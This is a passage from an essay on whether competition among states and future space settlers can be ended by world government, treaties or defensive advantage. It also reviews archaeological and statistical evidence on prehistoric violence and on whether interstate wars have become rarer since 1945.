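States would find such agreements easier if they wanted similar things. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's work on how wealth affects conflict. A rich neighbour is more worth attacking, but people who are already rich have less use for what they could take, and Garfinkel argues that the second effect is stronger. His argument depends on how humans value money, and whoever makes the decisions in the far future might value it differently.

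Political values could converge too. If a socialist and a conservative disagree mainly about which policies reduce poverty, better social science might help them agree. Some philosophers also expect careful reflection to lead people to the same moral views, though people who start from different values might well end up with different ones. Even shared values wouldn't end competition if they are selfish, because two rulers who each want to run the world can't both succeed.

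Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

This holds if competition always prevails when all three conditions are absent. It is only a lower bound because competition might also prevail in other cases, such as under a world government that never used its power to restrain competition. Assadi gives no estimates of his own, and the values in this table are invented.

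| | No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances for the first two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Distrust also blocks treaties | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Confident optimist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

The second row shows why the probabilities have to be conditional. If states distrust each other too much to form a government, they will probably also struggle to coordinate by treaty, so the second failure is more likely if the first has happened. To get the bound below 1%, the optimist has to give each condition an 80% chance of holding even if the ones before it have failed.

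The calculation leaves out the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI systems first. If that chance were 10%, the bound in the first row would fall from 0.15 to 0.135. A critic could also reject the premise, since people might get lucky and like where competition takes them. If competition prevailed in only 80% of the cases where all three conditions were missing, 0.15 would become 0.12. None of these figures is a probability of war, because states could compete forever by trading, inventing and settling new land, and hardly ever fight.

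### When attack doesn't pay

Of Assadi's conditions, only a strong defence would let states keep both their independence and the peace without agreeing on anything. Suppose B holds a prize worth 100. If A attacked, it would have a 5% chance of taking the prize, and it would lose 10 in the fighting whether or not it won. A would end up 5 worse off on average, so it can't credibly threaten to attack, and B can keep the whole prize without any promise from A. If A grew stronger and its chance rose to 9%, attacking would still leave it 1 worse off on average. Shifts in power can cause wars when the odds are more even, but they would do little harm when defence is this strong.

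Assadi suggests that the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean once had this kind of protection, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. It ended when ships improved. The British founded a penal colony there in 1858, and disease killed most of the people living nearby. The islanders of North Sentinel still live in isolation, but now partly because Indian law forbids outsiders to approach. A defensive advantage therefore protects people in the long run only if it survives new technology.

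It also has to be widely shared. Assadi points out that if one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others didn't, it might be able to conquer the world. A shield that every state had would prevent nuclear attack but might make conquest with ordinary weapons possible again.

If defence eventually becomes dominant, groups that care about something other than winning could compete hard until they were safe and then live as they liked. They would have to put off much of what they wanted, perhaps for a very long time. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another, which would make attacks between them impossible.

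### Selection among the peaceful

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that even safe borders might not end competition. If some people spend part of what they have on friendship, music and sport, while others spend everything on getting more, the second group will grow faster. In one of his scenarios, life becomes endless dull work because anyone who lives differently falls behind. In another, people copy their minds onto computers and gradually outsource arithmetic, language and even decisions to specialised programs, until perhaps no conscious being is left to enjoy the wealth.

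Bostrom argues that birth rates are falling because our desires haven't yet adapted to modern conditions, so the decline doesn't contradict the idea that whatever grows fastest takes over. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, had about nine children per woman in a study from the 1950s. If such differences lasted and children kept their parents' customs, large families would eventually become normal again. Among minds that could copy themselves instantly, rapid reproduction would become normal much sooner.

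A country could tax the relentless workers and subsidise everyone else. But this would make it less productive than a country that did neither, so selection would continue between countries. If two economies start at the same size and one grows a tenth of a percentage point faster each year, the slower one's share of their combined output falls to about 27% after a thousand years and below 1% after five thousand. The slower country might foresee this and give up its policy long before then. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of selection, because it would have no outside competitors.

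His conclusion seems to rule out Assadi's third condition, but the two writers are partly worried about different things. Bostrom distinguishes between a group that dies out and one that survives with an ever smaller share of the world's resources. A strong defence could keep a group from dying out, but its share would still shrink as the faster group took everything that nobody owned yet. Bostrom considers that a disaster too, since others could have used those resources for something worthwhile, but someone who only wants their own community to survive needn't agree.

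In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete in the long run with values that favour growth for its own sake. One reader guessed that leaving alone rivals who hold such growth-focused values would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value, and that much more could be lost if defence in space turned out to be weak. Nobody knows enough about fighting in space to rely much on this estimate.

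### Settlers nobody can call back

Space could keep providing room for new rivals. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) imagined settlers spreading from star to star, with each star going to whoever arrives first. Each colony builds up its resources and then launches ships to stars further out. A colony that spends its resources on comfort launches later or sends fewer ships, and finds the next stars taken. After enough rounds, nearly everyone at the frontier descends from settlers who expanded at the fastest pace they could sustain, whatever the first settlers wanted.

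A government on Earth could stop this early on, while its technology was still improving, by sending later, faster ships to overtake any settlers who broke the rules. Once technology stopped improving, ships sent from home could no longer catch the leaders. Punishment would also be very slow. If a colony 100 light-years away rebelled, Earth would learn of it a century later, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another thousand years to get there. Britain lost the American War of Independence even though news of the first fighting in Massachusetts in 1775 took only about six weeks to reach London.

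Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that a moderately developed space colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. Rivals would race to settle empty stars and mostly leave settled ones alone, though they might still be able to destroy a colony from far away. On these assumptions, competition never ends but wars of conquest are rarely worthwhile. Hanson is modest about this detailed forecast, claiming at least a 5% chance that it describes at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

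The picture also depends on there being many generations. Suppose one settler in a thousand follows a strategy that leaves 10% more descendants per generation. After 100 generations, about 93% of settlers would follow it, but after three generations only about 0.13% would. In the model in *Space races*, settlers cross very long distances in a few generations, so selection has much less time to change them.

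Bostrom suggests that a singleton could hold together across such distances by sending out only settlers who had a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could wait to expand until it knew how to check for this. Distance would then matter less, because the settlers would obey without fear of punishment. But the checks would have to be extremely reliable, since a single disobedient ship could found a line of rivals.

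### Rivals in the solar system

Deudney worries about settlements much closer to Earth, on Mars, on asteroids and in large space stations. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that spreading to several planets would probably create a new anarchy of separate worlds that would be very prone to total war. According to Cody_Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), Deudney thinks geography would make it impossible to govern these worlds together, and that their people would diverge in values and even in body as they adapted to places unlike Earth. This is Waltz's problem on a larger scale, and Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* notes that Deudney uses the same language of anarchy.

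New weapons would make the rivalry worse. Settlers would want to move asteroids to use them, and anyone who can move an asteroid can aim it at a planet. Deudney thinks such "planetoid bombs" could be millions of times more destructive than all nuclear weapons combined. Earth would be an easy target because it has a deep gravity well, so its people would need far more energy to send something up than their enemies would need to drop something down. A state on Mars might have little hope of occupying Earth but could still attack it to remove a threat.

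Distance alone doesn't seem to rule out a common government within the solar system. A radio message takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, while the American government of 1789 could wait weeks for a letter from Georgia. A trip to Mars would take many months with present technology, but the ships that founded the first British colony in Australia took eight months to get there, and Britain ruled it for generations. Deudney's argument is therefore stronger where it relies on people growing apart, since colonists who could support themselves and no longer felt any tie to Earth would be hard to keep under a common government.

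A critical reply in The Space Review compares each of Deudney's six main threats with and without space settlements, which his book does not do. This matters because a government could learn to steer asteroids without settling space. A settlement would still add a new danger, because people living there could attack Earth without destroying their own home.

Deudney wants humanity to give up settling space for at least a few centuries. Fenwick objects that Deudney says too little about the force this would require. A single rich state that refused could start a colony, so the ban would need either a world government or an agreement that every capable state kept for centuries. If states could manage that, they would already have overcome much of the distrust that makes Deudney fear space settlement.

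### How rivals might live with competition

States might limit competition to peaceful forms. Inside a country, a government does this by punishing firms that burn down their rivals' factories. States have no government above them, but they can still give up force if they have more to lose than to gain by attacking, or if they trust each other as France and Germany now do. They would need a strong world government only if neither condition held and some powerful state wanted to fight.

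Peaceful competition would largely address Waltz's worry about war, but not Assadi's. For decades countries cut taxes on companies to attract business from one another. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals. But in June 2025 the other members of the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules. States can limit this kind of competition by agreement, though the most powerful may insist on an exception.

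Selection may also favour those who cooperate. Hanson himself expects groups of settlers to share routes and keep out predators, because they would waste less if they didn't race each other to the same star. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) links cooperation to diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a resource is worth less than the one before. Suppose two settlers each hold 4 units, and the value of a holding is its square root. Each holding is then worth 2, and all 8 units together would be worth about 2.8 to a single owner. If the settlers fought for everything with even odds, each could expect half of that, or about 1.4. Both would do better to keep what they had, even if the fight destroyed nothing.

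This kind of restraint doesn't require a world government, but it has limits. A settler who values every extra star as much as the last has no such reason to stop. People who cooperate well may also use that ability to defeat outsiders, as the history of states formed through war suggests, so selection for cooperation could produce fewer and larger rivals instead of peace. Bostrom suggests that future minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance. An alliance that grew until it had no rivals would be a singleton, though it might not look much like a government.

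Optimists can also say that past failures to coordinate are weak evidence about the future. Assadi accepts that Stone Age people had no means of deciding together whether to farm. Governments on different continents couldn't consult each other within a day until telegraph cables linked them in the nineteenth century, so their record of coordination covers only about 150 years. It includes two world wars and the spread of nuclear weapons, but also the eradication of smallpox and the near-elimination of CFCs. That record is too short and mixed to show that states can't control their competition, and it supports the case for lasting treaties as much as the case for a world government.

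## Violence from prehistoric communities to modern states

Distant governments have worked together for only a short time, but some people have lived under states for about five thousand years. If a common authority stops its subjects from killing one another, people living in states should have died violently less often than people living outside them. That would support the idea that an authority can keep the peace where promises between rivals fail, though it wouldn't show that a world government is coming.

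### Keeley's and Pinker's numbers

The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley, in *War Before Civilization* (1996), accused his colleagues of "pacifying the past" by ignoring signs of prehistoric war. He gathered figures from excavations and anthropologists' reports. According to Turchin, in *The War over War*, Keeley found that people in societies without states were about ten times as likely to die in war as people in the twentieth century.

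Some of these figures come from counting skeletons with wounds, and others come from anthropologists who asked people how their relatives had died. Each figure is either the share of all deaths that war caused or the number of war deaths per 100,000 people per year. If 3% of a population dies each year, a war death rate of 500 per 100,000 means that war causes about one death in six.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the comparison famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He estimated that war caused an average of about 15% of deaths across 21 prehistoric sites. In stateless societies that anthropologists had studied, he put war deaths at an average of 524 per 100,000 people per year. His figures for the twentieth century were 144 for Germany and about 60 for the whole world, the latter including genocides and man-made famines. He concluded that violent death fell about fivefold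 when people moved from foraging to settled life under governments.

Azar Gat, a historian of war, makes a similar case about foragers. Books such as *Never in Anger* had celebrated the Inuit of mid-Arctic Canada as peaceful, but Gat (2015) notes that their rate of violent death was ten times the American rate of 1990. That would be roughly 90 per 100,000 per year, which is very high by modern standards but only about a sixth of Pinker's average for war alone.

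### How conquest might make people safer

Carneiro argued that war built the first states. In *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), the historian Ian Morris added that conquerors had a selfish reason to stop their new subjects from fighting each other, because people who kill each other and burn each other's crops pay less tax. In his account, war produced larger states over thousands of years, and these kept the peace among more people, who could then trade and grow richer.

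Morris estimated that violence caused 10 to 20% of deaths in Stone Age societies but only 1 or 2% in the twentieth century. He didn't think every war contributed to this decline. In his account, horsemen from the steppes broke up large empires in Europe and Asia between about AD 200 and 1400, and violence rose again.

Some of the most direct evidence for his mechanism comes from places where people could still remember life before a government arrived. The anthropologist Richard Lee counted 22 killings between 1920 and 1955 among the !Kung foragers of the Kalahari, a population of about 1,500. That is about 42 per 100,000 people per year. In 1948 a headman from the neighbouring Tswana people began to hear their disputes, and Lee recorded no killings from 1956 to 1969. At the old rate, there would have been about nine. This is a single small population, but the change is unlikely to be due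 to chance.

Pinker also points to Europe, where the murder rate fell 10- to 50-fold from the Middle Ages to the twentieth century, according to Scientific American's *Steven Pinker*. Over the same centuries, kings and their courts took over punishing murder from the victims' families. Other things changed too, but court records and coroners' rolls are far better evidence than scattered graves.

But a ruler's interest in keeping taxpayers alive doesn't protect everyone. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia killed or starved about a fifth of its own people, a larger share than the average at Pinker's prehistoric sites.

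### Which sites and which societies

In *Pinker's List*, the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson (2013) argued that Pinker had exaggerated prehistoric war deaths by relying on sites with unusually many victims. One of them is Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers killed nearly 500 villagers around 1325. Pinker's list puts the share of deaths caused by war there at 60%. A mass grave proves that a massacre took place, but we would also need the graves of people nearby who died of other causes to estimate how often people in the region died in war.

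In 2016 José María Gómez and his colleagues published estimates from a much broader collection of data. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson pointed out that killing accounted for only about 2% of deaths in the study's earliest human populations. People usually cite a figure of 15 to 25%.

Estimates of prehistoric violence also depend on which living peoples stand in for the distant past. Many of those with the highest recorded rates of violence, such as the Dani of New Guinea, grow crops and live in settled villages, whereas humans were mobile foragers for most of their history. Mobile foragers own little worth stealing and can move away from a conflict. If violence rose when people settled down and fell again under states, states may have solved a problem that was still fairly new.

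Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg studied killings in 21 mobile foraging societies. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* reports that, on average, 56% of violent deaths happened within a community and 38% between communities. Most of the killing was closer to murder than to war, although some societies, such as the Tiwi of northern Australia, often fought their neighbours.

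Pinker responds in *Steve Pinker on John Horgan's view of war* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) by citing Gat's view that defenders of a peaceful past have steadily retreated, first denying that people without states killed each other, then that the killing was war, and then that it happened often. Pinker adds that several relatives of a murdered man often avenge him together, so a murder can easily become a fight between groups.

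Whether people are killed by neighbours or by outsiders makes no difference to how safe a society is. Fry's distinction between murder and war therefore does little to weaken the claim that states protect their subjects from each other. It is a stronger objection to the claim that war has declined, because a fall in murders doesn't count as a decline in war.

### What bones miss

Anthropologists often arrived after colonial rule, guns or new diseases had changed how people fought. Skeletons from before those changes avoid that problem, but an arrow in the stomach may leave no mark on bone. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* reports that only 68% of victims of fatal assaults today have injured bones.

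*Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* compiles data on 2,363 people from six parts of Neolithic Europe, where farmers lived without states. Averaged across the regions, 3.2% had a lethal head injury and another 7.8% had a head injury they survived. If all the lethal injuries were killings, and they represent 68% of all killings, violence killed nearly 5% of these people. Examining only skulls must miss more killings than examining whole skeletons, but it would have to miss almost four in five for the true share to reach 15%.

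A wound doesn't show who inflicted it. In a collection of more than 1,400 Aboriginal Australian skeletons, 3.9% of men and 5.0% of women had the kind of forearm fracture people get when they raise an arm to block a blow. *Aboriginal Australian weapons and human efficiency* notes that the cause could have been domestic violence, a fight between camps or formal combat. Whatever definition of war is used, only some of these would count.

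Missing bones can make the less violent of two populations look like the more violent one. Beier, Santon and Rathmann (2024), in *Estimating trauma prevalence from incomplete human skeletal remains*, simulated two sets of skulls, with injuries in 10% of one and 30% of the other, and then deleted pieces at random. The usual method counts only skulls that are at least three-quarters complete. The more pieces were missing, the more often this method gave the wrong set the higher injury rate. A statistical model that used every fragment did better, but neither method was fully reliable when most of the bone was missing, as it often is with the oldest remains.

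Death counts also leave out people who fled. In *Landscape of fear*, Kondor, Bennett and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that flight from conflict could by itself cause long population declines, because refugees crowd into safer places and strain the food supply there. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe praised the caution of Violence Trends' *Violence Before Agriculture* and called the data on war deaths in small societies "exceptionally fragile".

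### Ten deaths in a band of a hundred

Suppose a raid kills 10 people in a band of 100, and a war kills 1 million people in a state of 100 million. The war kills 100,000 times as many people, but a member of the band is ten times as likely to be killed (10% versus 1%).

The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt argued in 2017 that such percentages make small societies look more violent than they are. They compared yearly war deaths in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without states, and the countries that fought in the two world wars. Among humans, larger populations lost a smaller share of their members but more people in total. Among the chimpanzees, the number of deaths was unrelated to community size, according to Vridar's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019). Falk told Scientific American that small communities aren't necessarily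 more violent, only more vulnerable, much as a person is in more danger alone in a dark alley than at a football game.

Pinker called this "mindless curve-fitting". The Soviet Union lost far more people than India in the Second World War, which he attributed more to Hitler's decision to invade it than to the two countries' populations. He also rightly objected to the claim that deaths rise exponentially with population. If the share of people killed falls as populations grow, total deaths must be growing more slowly than the population.

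A more basic problem is that researchers may hear only about the bands that were raided. Suppose 100 million people live in a million bands of 100. If one band in ten loses 10 people in a raid and the rest live in peace, 1 million people die, as many as in the state's war. Anyone who studied only the raided bands would report a 10% risk of death, when the true risk across all bands was 1%.

Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, tried to measure the effect of scale. They modelled the number of people a society commits to fighting, W, as

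W = K × P^X

where P is its population and K is a constant. If X is below 1, larger societies commit a smaller share of their people. Small societies can call on nearly every man who has learned to fight, whereas a state has to feed, arm and house its army. Across 295 societies the estimate of X was 0.86, which means that a society a million times larger than another would have about a seventh of the share in its fighting force.

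For deaths, they used 65 national records from the two world wars and found an exponent of 0.82. None of those countries resembled a band, but if the same exponent also applied to societies that small, and a band of 100 lost 10 people, we would expect a state of 100 million to lose about 830,000. A loss of 1 million would be slightly more than its size predicts. However, the margin of error on the exponent runs from 0.61 to 1.03, so the expected loss could be anywhere from about 46,000 to 15 million, and the share killed might not fall with population at all.

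Oka and colleagues conclude that population explains the pattern better than political organisation does, but political organisation may matter more than they conclude. When they analysed the 18 small-scale societies and the 277 states separately, X was 0.96 in both groups, so the share of fighters hardly fell with size within either group. Much of the overall fall seems to come from the gap between small-scale societies and states, which is also where governments appear.

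They point out that all their data on small societies come from times of conflict. When they compared these societies with modern states that were at war or had conscription, they found no statistically significant difference in how many people fought, after adjusting for population. But with only 18 small societies, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Even if a scaling law fit perfectly, people in large societies would still face a lower risk, because most of them live far from any enemy and never have to fight. The scaling argument does weaken the inference that civilisation made people gentler. But it can't easily show that government is irrelevant, since nobody has ever kept 100 million people together without one.

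### Newer evidence from skeletons and genes

Long-term studies of one region avoid some of these problems because they compare people from the same place before and after states appeared. *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak, 2023) covers 3,539 skeletons from seven countries. Head injuries and weapon wounds were most common between about 4500 and 3300 BC, when the first cities and weak early states appeared. They became less common in the Bronze Age, as kings built up courts and issued written laws. By the Iron Age they were more common again, after a long drought, the collapse of several states and the rise of conquering empires.

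This fits Morris's argument fairly well, though Baten and colleagues don't claim to have shown that states caused the decline. The earliest periods fit less well. In the statistical model they prefer, Neolithic villagers had fewer injuries than people in the Early Bronze Age, and only people in the Middle Bronze Age had fewer still. The margins of error overlap, so mature states may only have brought violence back down from a peak that came with the first cities.

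Evidence from the Andes shows even less sign that states reduced violence. In *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, McCool, Wilson and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 8,000 skeletons from 10,000 years. On the coast, their model estimated an 82% chance that a person had no violent injury, whether political organisation was simple or imperial. Inland, the chance fell by about one percentage point as states became more complex. The chance varied much more with population density, from 70% to about 82% on the coast, and a stable climate was also associated with peace. McCool and colleagues call the result for states tentative, partly because archaeologists don't all define a state in the same way.

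An average across many places can hide what happened in one of them. In the Nazca highlands of Peru, the average number of injuries per skull rose from 0.10 to 0.80 after the period when the Wari empire dominated much of the region, according to *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict, Food Insecurity*. The empire may have kept the peace until then, but the climate also got worse, and research that Baten and colleagues cite attributes the fighting to competition for scarcer resources.

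Genetic evidence once seemed to show killing on an enormous scale. Several thousand years ago, the diversity of Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, fell sharply in many parts of the world, but the diversity of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, did not. *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups* (Zeng, Aw and Feldman, 2018) proposed that clans of related men had competed and wiped each other out. Because the men of a clan had nearly identical Y chromosomes, destroying a clan could end a whole male line. The paper's model assumed that violence killed 15% of men in every generation.

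*Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck* (Guyon, Guez and colleagues, 2024) simulates a large fall in Y-chromosome diversity without any killing. In the simulation, some clans had more children than others, and clans that grew too big split along family lines, so that close relatives stayed together. Small clans then died out by chance, along with their Y chromosomes. The genetic pattern is therefore compatible with both a violent past and a fairly peaceful one, so nobody can use it to estimate how many men died in war.

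### Peace at home and war abroad

All this supports a modest version of Morris's claim. Governments that can enforce their laws often reduce killing among their own subjects, as evidence from the !Kung and medieval Europe suggests. It is much less certain how far people in early states were safer than people without states, and Pinker's estimate of a fivefold fall is more precise than the evidence allows.

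A ruler who keeps the peace at home may also have more soldiers to send abroad. Baten and colleagues think Bronze Age Mesopotamia redirected some of its violence abroad. Injuries appear in 6.3% of Mesopotamian skeletons, compared with 18.6% of those from Iran, and they cluster along the eastern borders where Mesopotamian kings boasted of campaigning. In Europe, too, murder became rarer during the centuries in which states raised larger armies and fought the Thirty Years' War and two world wars.

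Larger states do not seem to spare more of their enemies either. In *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Basava (2025) coded how 73 societies treated different kinds of people on the other side, and found little or no link between indiscriminate killing and a society's population, levels of government or centralisation.

The growth of states could therefore make people safer from their neighbours without making states less likely to fight. Skeletons rarely show whether a wound came from a war between two governments, and most of the societies in these comparisons had no government. We have to count wars between states to find out whether they have become rarer, and the standard dataset begins only in 1816.

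## Whether wars between states have become rarer

Historians know which governments fought in wars since 1816 and roughly how many soldiers died. The two world wars began 25 years apart, and no later war has come close to either in size. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea between 1950 and 1953, but no two great powers have gone to war since. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years since 1945 the "long peace".

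Pinker made this period a central part of his case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He credited it to democracy, trade, international organisations and a growing respect for reason and human rights, rather than luck. He also saw, less confidently, a "new peace" after 1989, as civil wars and mass killings claimed fewer lives. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the decline of war*, point out that nobody on either side of this debate considers another enormous war impossible. The two sides disagree about whether one has become less likely, and a peaceful period that came about by chance could look much like a real fall in the risk.

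### How luck could produce a long peace

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, gave the sceptics their model in the 1940s. He proposed that wars begin at random but at a constant average rate, so a peaceful decade makes a war next year neither more nor less likely. He also proposed that their sizes follow a power law:

Pr(x) ∝ x^−α

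Here x is the number of battle deaths and α is a constant above 1. The larger α is, the rarer big wars are compared with small ones. The model is stationary, because neither α nor the rate at which wars begin changes over time.

The best estimate of the power-law exponent α for interstate wars is 1.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times rarer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses human height to show how strange such a distribution is. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who met these people in random order would see long runs of tiny ones and might easily conclude that giants no longer existed.

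The median interstate war since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. In Spagat and van Weezel's data, two of the 362 wars up to 1945, or about 0.6%, were at least as deadly as the First World War. They calculate that if every later war had the same chance of becoming that deadly, there would be about a 30% chance that none of the next 200 wars did. There were 212 wars of all kinds between 1946 and 2007, so the absence of a third world war is only weak evidence that such wars have become less likely.

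### Clauset's test

Clauset, a computer scientist, tested Richardson's model on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, using the standard Correlates of War dataset. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Both parts of the model fit the data, although the power law fits only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

Clauset called a war large if it was among the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Between 1823 and 1939, 19 large wars began, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated many histories, keeping the wars' real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the real sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a run at least as quiet as the long peace of 1940 to 2003, with no more than five large wars in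 64 years. About 11% contained a run as violent as the one from 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

The 62% figure covers quiet runs anywhere in the 181 years. That is a fair test if people noticed the long peace first and looked for reasons afterwards. But 1945 brought nuclear weapons and the United Nations, which gave people reasons to expect a change, so we can also ask how often chance would make this particular period so quiet. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts 38 interstate wars since 1946 in the same dataset. If each had a one in four chance of being large, we would expect nine or ten large wars, and there would be five or fewer only about 6% of the time. Luck is still a possible explanation, but a less plausible one than the 62% figure suggests.

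Clauset also simulated future wars to estimate how long the post-war pattern would have to last before luck became an implausible explanation for it. If a large war kept starting every 12.8 years, it would take about another century before 95% of the simulated histories were more violent than the real one. Even if no large war had started after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less.

His model gives a 43% chance per century of an interstate war at least as deadly as the Second World War. He estimates the average gap between such wars at about 161 years.

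Clauset can't explain why such a simple model fits two centuries in which population, trade, weapons and the number of states all changed so much. He raises the possibility that Europe became more peaceful while Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became less so, and that the two changes happened to cancel out. If that is right, the constant rate is a coincidence, and we have little reason to expect it to last.

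### What a failed test leaves open

A test can fail to find a change because nothing changed or because there was too little data to detect one. Spagat and van Weezel imagine a coin that lands heads half the time for 500 flips and only 30% of the time for the next 65. We would expect about 270 heads in all. A fair coin would produce that few or fewer about 15% of the time, so someone who looked only at the total would still believe the coin was fair.

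Other hypotheses also pass the test that Richardson's model passes. Suppose that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became practically impossible after 1945. No war since then has come close to that size, so the record fits this hypothesis at least as well as it fits a constant danger.

Clauset accepts that he can't rule out a change, but says it "cannot have been a dramatic shift". This seems too strong for the largest wars. A sharp fall in the number of ordinary wars would become visible within decades. But if a kind of war that used to happen once in 161 years had stopped altogether, 60 or 80 years of data could hardly show it.

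### Signs of a change after 1945

Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician at the University of Oslo, found signs of a change in the same 95 wars Clauset used. In *Towards a more peaceful world* (2018), he allowed the exponent α to change once and searched for the date that best separated the two periods. That date was 7 February 1965, which is listed in the dataset as the start of a new phase of the Vietnam War. Among wars above Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths, α was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it, so very large wars seem to have become rarer compared with moderately large ones.

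Hjort chose the date because it gave the clearest difference, which makes the result look more impressive than it is. If he had chosen it in advance, chance would produce such a difference only 0.7% of the time. A test designed to detect a change at an unknown date gave a figure of 6%, and a more general test found nothing significant. Hjort warns that the date is very uncertain and that a change in the world's wars was probably less abrupt.

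The two exponents imply very different risks of the largest wars. If the later one, 1.93, is right, and wars above the threshold keep starting as often as they did between 1965 and 2003, a war as deadly as the Second World War would happen about once in 3,700 years. Hjort doesn't extrapolate this far, and there is good reason for caution, because the later exponent is based on only 14 wars. The ordinary margin of error for so few wars allows anything from about once in 140 years to about once in 250,000 years. So the record is compatible both with Clauset's estimate and with the risk of such a war having almost vanished.

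Hjort later developed this work with Céline Cunen and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård. They found that 1950 was also a plausible date for the change, and replaced the power law with the inverse Burr, a distribution from insurance mathematics.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for changes in the sizes of wars without assuming in advance how many changes there had been. Their method divides a list of wars, ordered by starting date, wherever the sizes before and after seem to come from different distributions. A few enormous wars can make such methods find changes that aren't there. On simulated lists with no change, the more cautious of their two procedures still found at least one about 45% of the time, and the other did much worse. Fagan and colleagues therefore put most trust in dates that both procedures identified.

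They applied the method to all the wars in the Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial ones. When they did not adjust for population, both procedures found a change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. A revised list of wars by the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch gave a less clear result. When they divided deaths by world population, the change they were most confident about in that list came in 1994, soon after the end of the Cold War.

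These dates suggest that the period from about 1910 to 1950 was unusually violent. They give less support to the idea that humanity has since become more peaceful than ever before, because wars after 1946 might have returned to their nineteenth-century sizes. Most of the wars in the combined lists were also not between states, so the results alone can't show that governments have become more reluctant to fight each other.

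### Deaths per head

The case for a decline looks stronger when researchers divide deaths by population. The world had about 1.26 billion people in 1850 and 6.9 billion in 2010, so a war with the same death toll would have killed a share of the world's population about four fifths smaller in 2010.

Spagat and van Weezel used Gleditsch's list of 574 wars between 1816 and 2007, 136 of them between states. They calculated the share of wars up to 1945 that reached a given number of deaths per head, then the probability of so few wars of that size afterwards if the share had stayed the same. The Second World War was the only one of the 362 wars up to 1945 to kill as many as 781 people per 100,000. At that rate, each of the 212 later wars would have had a 1 in 362 chance of reaching that level, and the chance that none of them would is (361/362)^212, or 56%.

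| Wars at least as deadly per head as | Up to 1945 | 1946–2007 | Chance of so few later wars if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1 of 362 | 0 of 212 | 56% |
| First World War | 2 of 362 | 0 of 212 | 31% |
| American Civil War | 3 of 362 | 0 of 212 | 17% |
| Chinese Civil War from 1946 | 3 of 362 | 1 of 212 | 47% |

None of these figures comes close to the usual 5% threshold for rejecting luck. But when Spagat and van Weezel moved the break from 1945 to 1950, the chance fell below 5% for a wide range of war sizes, and sometimes below 1%. It fell because the Korean War and the later phase of the Chinese Civil War had moved into the earlier, more violent period, which now contained all eight of the deadliest wars per head. This makes the result less convincing, since the peaceful period begins just after two enormous wars had started. Their best defence of the 1950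 date is that other researchers had found a change around then without choosing the date in advance.

The evidence was weaker for interstate wars alone, probably because there were fewer of them, and nothing similar appeared when deaths were not divided by population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found much the same contrast with a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable a decline is instead of only accepting or rejecting it. He tested every possible break point over more than a century. Measured by absolute deaths, the average probability that wars had become smaller never exceeded 37%. Measured by deaths per head, it passed 66%, the level at which he calls a decline likely, and 1947 was the most likely date.

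Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that a larger population anywhere makes every war bigger. Doubling Canada's population, for example, would have to make a war in Yemen more violent. He is right that this would be a poor theory of why wars grow. The average person's risk of dying in a war has probably still fallen. But Christiano's forecast requires that governments have become better at avoiding war, and the lower risk doesn't show that they have.

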